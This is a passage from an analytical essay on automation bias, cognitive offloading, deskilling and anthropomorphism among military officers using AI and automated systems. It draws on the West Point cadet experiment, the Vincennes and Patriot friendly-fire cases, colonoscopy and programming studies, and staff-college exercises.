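Members of the public do not choose targets, so their answers may be a poor guide to how officers would respond. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, offered a tiny amount of course credit, and got 236 complete responses. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

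The cadets knew more about AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average background score was 0.41, against 0.25 for the civilians. They were also more enthusiastic about it and more worried by it. The researchers report net agreement, which is the percentage who agree with a statement minus the percentage who disagree:

| Statement about AI | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
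| It is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| It is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| It is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| It is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

The last row is the most relevant to automation bias. The civilians tended to believe that AI is more accurate than people, while the cadets tended to doubt this. A cadet who thinks AI is useful, dangerous and fallible seems likely to check its work.

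To see whether they did, the researchers looked at the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| "Rejected" right AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
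| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The top and bottom rows both show how often participants followed wrong advice, but they use different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are roughly double because they cover only the rounds where the advice was wrong, which were about half the total. The researchers also adjusted these last two figures for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. The bottom row is the better guide to what happens when a machine makes a mistake. In both rows, the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the civilians.

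The middle row is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues describe it as algorithm aversion and conclude that the cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. They say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer. But there were 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice appeared in 44 per cent of rounds. That would produce about 519 rounds with AI advice, almost exactly the 516 in the table. The civilian total matches too. The "rejections" therefore probably include many people who had already given the right answer, saw the AI agree, and kept it.

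If the AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, the cadets would have rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten, which is hard to believe of people who say they find AI so useful. There could be a real difference in either direction despite the near-tie between 44.4 and 45.1 per cent. The paper also acknowledges that people may have kept their first answer because they were confident in themselves, not because they distrusted the algorithm. The experiment therefore provides a fair amount of evidence about automation bias but rather little about aversion.

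The cadets also seem to have used the advice sensibly. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as fully tested, while the civilians barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Neither group cared much whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

### How far the cadet result reaches

The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and ChatGPT became widely known in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap doesn't matter because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI. This is a fair point about the task but a weaker one about trust, since three years of using chatbots could have taught people that AI makes mistakes. The cadets also attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries, and the adjusted figures do not correct for country.

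The difference in skill is a more serious problem. In the practice rounds the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, which is barely better than chance when there are two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser with "extensive testing and training", and nobody had told the respondents that the advice would be wrong about half the time. Some of what the researchers coded as automation bias may have been a reasonable response by people who knew they were bad at the task. The adjustment for practice scores should remove part of this difference, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

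It isn't clear what made the cadets better, either. The researchers suggest the cadets' military and AI training, but say they can't prove it. In the adjusted analysis, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI had a detectable effect, and the gap between the groups remained after accounting for both. This is some evidence against the idea that knowing about AI made the difference. Other possible explanations are general training in making decisions, the kind of person who gets into West Point, or simple effort.

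The experiment could not detect omission errors, because respondents without advice had no chance to revise their answers. It also did not reproduce the conditions in which complacency should be worst. The advice was unreliable and the test lasted only ten rounds, whereas an officer using a targeting system may have seen it get hundreds of labels right that week. The stakes were also lower, because a cadet who misidentified a drawing of an aircraft did not kill anyone.

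The result undermines the idea that automation bias is a fixed weakness that soldiers inevitably show when using AI. Future officers can resist wrong advice fairly well when they can check it, though they still accepted about one wrong recommendation in twelve. Cadets may also differ from officers with twenty years' service. Paul Lushenko has run a survey experiment on trust in AI within the US military, and a study of cadets with Robert Sparrow. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work found that military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how to use and oversee it. These attitudes are encouraging, but they don't show how often an officer would approve a wrong target.

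### Iran Air Flight 655

Real accidents have stakes that the experiments lack, but their causes are harder to separate. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that identification. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* also says that the system identified a climbing civilian aircraft.

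The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), however, found that Aegis had collected accurate data, which showed the aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor, but had not labelled it an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that the system "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People had to identify the type, so the crew had no correct recommendation to reject.

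The crew's first mistake was closer to trusting a machine reading too much. Military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio signal. An operator on the *Vincennes* briefly picked up a code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the shared civil and military airport that the airliner had just left. Unusual atmospheric conditions were extending the range of the ship's IFF equipment, and the operator had left it pointed at the airport instead of following the airliner with it. The operator announced an F-14, the crew entered that label into the system, and almost nobody questioned it afterwards, though one officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight.

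Several sailors then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the recorded data showed it climbing. Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people under stress misperceive evidence that conflicts with what they expect. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. He testified that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he had found reliable.

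This is the closest the case comes to algorithm aversion, since an officer relied on colleagues when an accurate display was available. But he never looked at the display, so he did not weigh it against his colleagues' reports and prefer theirs. The endorsements differ on how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the reports might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that correct altitude readings would have been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still heading for the ship, it was not answering warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide.

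In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts much of the blame on the software's design. The crew's displays didn't indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so during the battle operators had to compare altitudes taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. After the disaster, Crowe recommended looking into adding one. Ding notes that the 153-page inquiry report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

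A later reconstruction by a naval officer, Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, suggests that a reused track number may have misled the crew. The *Vincennes* had first tracked the airliner as 4474. Aegis may then have changed this to 4131, a number assigned by another ship, and reused 4474 for a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Sailors who asked about 4474 would have received a correct report of a descending aircraft that was not the airliner. If this is what happened, they had trusted Aegis to keep the same number on the same aircraft, but were neither biased towards the machine nor averse to it.

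*AI Safety and Automation Bias* also uses the *Vincennes* to illustrate a Navy culture that favours human decisions over automated ones. Its evidence includes a training manual warning sailors that IFF equipment may malfunction. The manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the crew had learned. Overall, the *Vincennes* is good evidence that people under stress can ignore accurate data, but it is weak evidence for algorithm aversion.

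### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system is a better military example of automation bias. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In a third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy system. The US Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which fits a count of two allied aircraft and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Ding includes the F-16 incident and gets three out of twelve, or 25 per cent.

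John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that in the system's semi-automatic mode the software identifies and ranks threats, and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the software can fire unless a person intervenes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified aircraft, which is an error of commission by a human in the loop.

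As an RAF Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an IFF signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they shot the aircraft down. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

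The British inquiry also lists several factors unrelated to the Patriot crew's state of mind. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement.

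A more sceptical crew therefore probably could not have recognised the Tornado. They could have waited, but waiting might have killed them if the symbol on the screen had been a real missile. Their position was more like the hard rounds of the West Point experiment, where essential information was missing, than the easy ones, where a careful person could check the advice.

Still, there were good reasons to distrust the system as a whole. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq and in many earlier training exercises. It also compared the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

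That ratio matters because even a rare mistake can make most alarms false. Suppose the software recognised every enemy missile and mistook only one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile. In Iraq it would have raised nine true alarms and 41 false ones, so 82 per cent of its alarms would have been false. This invented error rate is much worse than Patriot's actual record of two aircraft shot down, but a system that correctly identifies 99.9 per cent of friendly flights can still be a poor guide to whether to fire. Patriot's success against missiles gave crews good reason to trust it in a missile attack, but much less reason to trust it in a sky full of friendly aircraft, where they had to use it.

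According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

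Ding again traces the trouble to procurement. Raytheon, the main contractor, upgraded the software under a process that brought in soldiers only at the end, when it was too late or too expensive to make basic changes. An Army study initially focused on the operators' alertness but eventually warned against blaming them too much. A technical fault may also have contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. When Patriot radars close to one another tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false ballistic missile track.

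This explanation is compatible with automation bias. Poor design helps explain why the software gave wrong labels, while automation bias may help explain why the people who had to approve the shots didn't stop them. An army that relies on human approval as a safeguard needs to know about both.

"Bias" is a slightly misleading word for what the Patriot crews did. They trusted the machine because the Army had taught them to and its guidance made automatic engagement the default, not because they were lazy or inattentive. Kahn and colleagues blame the organisation's decisions, rather than an individual's automation bias, when standard procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Johnson lists automation bias among his cognitive factors, but in the clearest military case the excessive trust came largely from doctrine and training, so a more alert person at the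 same console might well have fired too.

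## Cognitive offloading, workload and loss of skill

The Patriot crews approved bad shots because the Army had trained them to trust the software. A more ordinary way for a staff to approve a machine's mistakes is to give it the work that would have exposed those mistakes. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), by Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, defines offloading as using physical action to reduce the information a person has to process, making a task less mentally demanding. Its examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. An officer offloads by letting a map program calculate a convoy's travel time or letting software search drone video.

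### Offloading and over-trust

Offloading is often wise. A supply officer who lets software add up the fuel for 400 vehicles will make fewer mistakes and have time to ask whether the bridge on the route will hold them. Over-trust can occur even when it saves no effort. Kahn and colleagues had the West Point cadets identify each aircraft before seeing any advice, so a cadet who then switched to a wrong answer had already done the work. Offloading and automation bias often occur together, but they need different remedies. Warnings that software can err may help an officer who trusts it too much, but they do little for one who knows that it errs and no longer has the time or skill to find the errors.

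To offload well, people have to compare their own abilities with the aid's, and they often misjudge, according to the highlights of Risko and Gilbert's paper, which appear in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested one such comparison with 1,237 American adults and 24 short tasks. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them, either alone or with the language model GPT-4o. People expected AI to save about 68 seconds per task. On average it saved no detectable time, although it cut 26 seconds from the harder tasks. On one logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but it added nearly two, largely because they had to make sense of a long and confusing answer.

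Participants with AI nevertheless reported less effort, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. The study used GPT-4o, an old model, and its tasks were nothing like targeting. But the same gap between effort and time could easily appear in a headquarters, where staff may believe they have saved an hour because the work felt easier.

### From a filter to a formality

Offloading can move a decision from an officer to a machine in four steps, even if nobody intends it:

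1. **The aid filters.** Software scans all the video and shows the officer a few dozen boxes. No staff could watch everything, so this is a real gain.
2. **The officer stops searching.** The boxes usually contain what matters, so the officer no longer looks at raw video or calls the patrol that drove through yesterday.
3. **The officer loses the knowledge needed to question the aid.** After a year the officer knows the town mainly from its boxes, and has never learned that farmers there park water tankers under netting. A successor who never searched the raw video starts at this point.
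4. **Approval becomes a formality.** The officer may still reject any target but has nothing on which to base a rejection.

An officer at the last step who accepts every label may not be biased, since that can be the best policy for someone who can't tell which labels are wrong.

An exercise at the US Army War College on 1 July 2025 illustrates why outside knowledge matters. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that Army strategists in training used a language model to help them propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor the model mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator noticed, having seen students leave it out ever since it faded from the news. That experience was in neither the scenario nor the students' papers. AI did not cause the omission, but it did not correct it either.

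A small addition to the earlier arithmetic separates the effects of workload and skill. There, *c* was the share of the machine's errors that people catch. Let *a* be the share of outputs that people check properly, and *s* the share of errors that a proper check finds. If errors are equally common among checked and unchecked outputs, then

*c* = *as*.

Suppose a machine gets 50 of 1,000 targets wrong. If officers check 80 per cent of the targets and find 75 per cent of the errors in those they check, they catch 30 errors and miss 20. If a heavier workload halves the share they check, they miss 35. If their skill then declines until a proper check finds only half the errors, they miss 40. The number of missed errors can therefore double without any change in the officers' attitude to the machine.

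### Minutes per target

If 20 people, the number in the 18th Airborne Corps exercises, did nothing but review targets for 12 hours a day, they would have a combined 14,400 minutes a day for checking. If they had to review 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get 14.4 minutes of one person's time, or 7.2 minutes from each of two people if two had to check it. The staffing is an assumption, not a report of what any headquarters did in a war.

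| Reviewers (assumed) | Targets a day | One person checks | Each of two people checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 10 | 1,000 | 7.2 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 10 | 5,000 | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |

A headquarters tends to move down this table when states compete on speed, or after staff cuts such as those the Pentagon made before the Iran war.

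The time available for each target can be less than 14.4 minutes. If briefings, meals and handovers take up a third of the shift, the average drops to 9.6 minutes. Targets also arrive in bursts. If half of them come in during the same two hours, each of those gets 4.8 minutes.

In another respect the figure is too pessimistic, because staffs prepare many targets before a war begins. An air base may have had a file for years, and the reviewer only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. If 800 of the 1,000 targets are like this and need three minutes each, reviewers can spend an hour on each of the other 200, which seems long enough for a serious review. However, three minutes is enough only if the file is current, and a reviewer can't establish that by reading it.

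Average times also don't show how people choose which targets to check. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 20 people working 12 hours each can check 480 targets a day, which is 48 per cent of 1,000 targets but less than 10 per cent of 5,000. They might sensibly concentrate on the doubtful targets, but they would need a way to identify them, and the obvious one is to use the software's own score.

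Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a September 2026 hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions. This is hard to dispute when a reviewer has 43 seconds per target, but with an hour per target, whether approval is enough depends much more on what the reviewer knows.

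Offloading can even add to someone else's workload. According to a Small Wars Journal account of AI-assisted staff training, intelligence and executive summaries that had rarely exceeded three pages grew to an average of 20. At two minutes a page, a commander would need 40 minutes to read one instead of six. The extra pages may have been useful, but there is no net saving if readers have to spend the hours that the staff saves in writing.

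### Doctors who used AI every week

Time to check an AI's analysis is of little use without the skill to check it. The best evidence on loss of skill comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites only one study that found that doctors' unassisted performance declined after they had used AI.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the work of 19 Polish doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 their four clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in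 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 examinations, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

This is a large fall in three months, but something other than lost skill may explain part of it. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier and later periods. The later group was slightly younger and included more men, differences that push the expected rate in opposite directions, and the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

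The doctors also became much busier. They did 795 of the examinations counted in the earlier period and 1,382 of those counted in the later one (648 without AI and 734 with it), an increase of 74 per cent. The later figure excludes the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the software arrived. Hurried or tired doctors could miss growths without having lost any skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

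Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested the idea again in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
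|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using the software than before. The result does not rule out a modest loss of skill. For the less experienced doctors, it is compatible with a fall of about a fifth in the odds of finding a growth, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. This group had also gained many months of practice by then, which could have hidden some decline.

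The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors had fallen into a habit of looking less carefully, which they could presumably break. Even a temporary habit would be dangerous in a headquarters if an enemy jammed its network.

These findings apply fairly well to an analyst who scans imagery for launchers, since that job is also a visual search for rare objects. An analyst who never works without the software might lose more skill than the Polish doctors, who kept practising without it. The findings are weak evidence about a commander who must decide whether a launcher is worth destroying. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an older case that is closer to ordinary staff work, a 2018 study of accountants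 who had relied on an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Programmers who learned with AI

Senior officers could lose skills by relying on AI, and officers who use it from the start of their careers may never acquire those skills. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant, but they were not significantly faster. All the programmers then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is what someone who supervises a machine most needs to do.

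Shen and Tamkin think the others learned more because they ran into more errors and had to solve them. The way people used the assistant seemed to matter as well:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Asked it repeatedly to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write the code, then asked for explanations | 2 | 86% |

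These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own methods, so the better learners may have asked better questions. Two larger comparisons are also limited because people chose for themselves whether to use AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite competition teams.

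These findings bear more on military education than on command in war. A quiz given minutes after a short task doesn't measure what a captain will remember after a year at staff college, and instructors there can require unaided work. Still, officers learn what a sound order looks like partly by writing poor ones, and an assistant that writes an acceptable first draft removes much of that practice.

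### What military exercises have recorded

Evidence about military staffs consists mostly of observations from exercises, which did not test officers' unaided skill before and after they used AI. In a second War College game, on 18 July 2025, a team asked a language model for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players took 30 minutes to realise this, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They call their evidence anecdotal, and half an hour is too short for anyone to lose a skill. The team had instead skipped drawing up its own plan, which would have forced it to count its resources.

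*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in which a few students could use a language model. The students used it most during mission analysis, the early stage in which planners work out what a task requires, and when they were working outside their own field. An artillery officer was much keener to use it when playing a supply planner. This may be sensible, since he wanted basic knowledge, which language models handle better than specialist questions. But it also means that officers rely on the model most where they are least able to spot its mistakes. The findings come from surveys and usage data, so they don't show how many of the model's mistakes the students missed.

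The evidence is thinner still for intelligence analysts. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in open-source intelligence. The survey found one directly relevant result, in which ten expert reviewers accepted deceptive reports on cyber threats as genuine as often as authentic ones. Ten reviewers are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the result concerns how well they detect fakes, not whether AI had weakened their ability to do so.

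### Where the saved attention goes

Three captains on the staff of a US brigade argue for cognitive offloading in an article for the Modern War Institute. During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, a plans officer described a defensive operation aloud for 20 minutes. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the correct format. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, and the captains say this gave it "cognitive time" to understand the problem and make decisions. Officers worked out the plan itself by hand at the map. They also used AI to generate awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

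The article is by the people who ran the experiment, which had no comparison group, but it openly reports the tools' errors. The tools got unit names wrong, invented control measures and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these mistakes, but they had presumably learned to write orders without AI, so it is hard to predict from their success how future chiefs would do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI use are much better evidence of how people apply skills they already have than of whether newcomers are forming them. A brigade could therefore report excellent orders for years while its future section chiefs learned less about writing them.

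There is better evidence from medicine that offloading can work. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI support reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44 per cent compared with the usual two readings per scan. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. Cancers that came to light between screenings were no more common, so radiologists did not find the extra cancers by missing others. Sánchez finds no similar gain in open-ended diagnosis, where doctors scored 76 per cent with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without. Checking a label is like reading a scan, but deciding whether a strike serves the aim of a campaign is much more open-ended than either.

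Planning can suffer when a team hands too much of it to AI. *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (2026) compares plans made by AI, by people and by both together at a digital agency. Planning by AI alone was faster and cheaper, but it identified fewer risks and worked less well when the project's scope changed. The proposed explanation is that a team given a finished plan never builds the shared understanding needed to adapt it. The study covered only one project at one firm, but soldiers will recognise the problem.

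Attention freed by AI also doesn't automatically go to judgment. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) summarises a survey in which office workers reported that generative AI shifted their effort from analysis to managing and integrating its output. Commanders can also use up the time saved by adding targets. Suppose 20 reviewers can handle 480 targets a day at 30 minutes each, and software takes over 20 of those minutes. The staff gains 20 minutes per target for harder questions if the number of targets stays the same, but gains none if the commander raises it to 1,440 a day. The best-known figures for Maven, on staff saved and targets processed, don't show that anyone thought longer about a target.

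To find out, an army would have to measure what officers do with the time. An experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College, described in Small Wars Journal, tested whether AI could match the quality of human mission analysis, but the quality of a document isn't a measure of how much thought its readers gave it. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) used a more useful design, randomly dividing 167 security analysts into three groups, each of which had to triage 25 emails. One group received the emails in random order. Another received them in an order set by AI, along with its verdicts and reasons. The last received them in that same order without knowing that AI was involved. Comparing the last two groups separates the benefit of a better order from the influence of the AI's verdicts and reasons.

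An army could run the same trial with targets and record how long officers spend on each. Some targets should be labeled wrongly, and others should be labeled correctly but require judgment, such as a real launcher beside a clinic or a bridge that the commander's own troops will need next week. If offloading frees attention for judgment, officers with the tool should spend longer on the cases that require judgment than officers without it, and question more of the strikes that conflict with the commander's aims. The army should then repeat the trial with the tool switched off, and again with the commander free to raise the number of targets.

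## Anthropomorphism and deference to machine advisers

An officer who has the time and skill to check a machine's advice may still defer to it, as people do to a confident colleague. Johnson partly attributes this to anthropomorphism, the last of his cognitive factors. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) defines anthropomorphism as the tendency to see humanlike traits, motives, intentions or emotions in the behaviour of things that aren't human. For example, a sailor who suspects the radar of hiding something is anthropomorphising it, but one who says it hates rain is probably joking.

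Their theory gives three reasons why people anthropomorphize more at some times than at others. First, people know more about humans than about anything else, and a humanlike cue prompts them to apply that knowledge. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, which describes Epley's research, lists eyes and a voice as examples of such cues. Second, people want to explain and predict whatever affects them, and assuming that it has intentions is a quick way to do so. Third, people who lack company look for it in objects.

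A chatbot on a military network can meet all these conditions at once. It writes in the first person, nobody on the staff can see how it works, and the officer using it may be alone on a night shift. Software that draws a yellow box around a truck in an image is just as opaque, but it doesn't converse with the officer or provide company.

### Attachment, understanding and authority

Suppose a staff has used the same planning assistant for a year and calls it Max. An officer attached to Max may keep using it after a more accurate program arrives. An officer who thinks Max understands what it is told might mention in the morning that the commander needs a certain bridge next week, then not check whether the evening's plan calls for destroying it. An officer who treats Max as an authority might notice the problem but drop the objection, assuming that Max is usually right.

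An officer who expects Max to have grasped the commander's wishes is clearly anthropomorphising it. Attachment and deference are less clear cases, though people often call them anthropomorphism too. People grow attached to cars, and navigators defer to clocks, without thinking that either has a mind. Some people may even defer to software because it isn't human and so doesn't get tired or angry. Taking away Max's name might weaken attachment without reducing deference.

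Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, expects soldiers to be especially prone to anthropomorphize AI, because machine learning is hard to understand and their lives may depend on working well with it. Designers also encourage this, since people find humanlike machines easier to accept. He fears that soldiers will mistake speed and accuracy for tactical competence, and that people who regard a machine as responsible for a decision will feel less responsible themselves.

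He also suggests, more speculatively, that soldiers might come to value a machine "teammate" above a human enemy. He acknowledges in a footnote that soldiers in all-human teams may also value their comrades above the enemy. He reports that drone pilots often form deep emotional bonds with the people they target, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that machines make killing impersonal.

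The article's weakest step is from anthropomorphism to overconfidence. Johnson equates automation bias with overestimating AI agents' capabilities, and treats this as a result of humanising them. But an analyst can overrate a classifier without imagining that it has a mind. Most of his evidence comes from civilian studies, and he concedes that the evidence linking anthropomorphism to riskier behaviour and accidents is "anecdotal". He therefore opposes a ban on humanlike design and prefers training and monitoring.

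### Bomb-disposal teams and their robots

The best-known military evidence concerns attachment to robots. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US bomb-disposal specialists about the remote-controlled robots they used to inspect and disarm explosives. Many had named their robots, and one team called theirs Danielle so that the team's youngest member would have "a woman to cuddle with at night". A sergeant whom Carpenter calls Brady named his Elly and coaxed it with "C'mon honey". After a bomb destroyed another robot, someone put up a sign addressed to its operator that read, "Why did you kill me?"

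They nevertheless all defined a robot as a tool or machine, and many didn't trust it much. The robots lost radio contact, got stuck, or spun in circles for no obvious reason. One soldier said that if his team felt anything towards them, "it would be anger and frustration". People can evidently be fond of a machine and still think it unreliable.

The operators said that the risk of losing a robot did not affect their decisions. Brady would always send the robot rather than a person. He did prefer to keep a familiar robot, which an observer could easily mistake for sentiment, but his reason was practical. Each robot had its own quirks, and replacing one after four months would mean learning another's.

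Carpenter was more worried than her interviewees. "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making," she said in a University of Washington article by Armstrong, *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*. Her interviews don't show this, but they don't rule it out either, since people may not notice or admit that they hesitated. The interviews also provide little evidence about deference, because these robots followed their operators' commands and gave no advice.

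### Kill decisions after random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested deference directly in a simulated drone campaign. They reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

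The robot described itself as fallible, but the participants didn't know that its advice was random. It contradicted them half the time, whether they were right or wrong. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer. When it disagreed, most of them changed it:

| Adviser | Participants | Changed their answer when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen | 135 | 58.3% |
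| Virtual humanoid that talked and gestured | 146 | 67.9% |
| Virtual machine with no human shape that talked | 139 | 68.9% |
| The same machine, giving its verdicts in a text box | 138 | 65.1% |

The people in the first row took part in a laboratory, and the other 423 online. In the laboratory, participants' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but when the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 53.8 per cent of the time. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

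Human likeness made little difference. A robot in the room was no more persuasive than its projection, and the online results differed by less than four percentage points. This was not a strong test, however, because participants saw only a small difference in human likeness between the online advisers. On a five-point scale, they rated the virtual humanoid 2.61 and the text-box machine 2.30. Even the text-box machine had introduced the task aloud.

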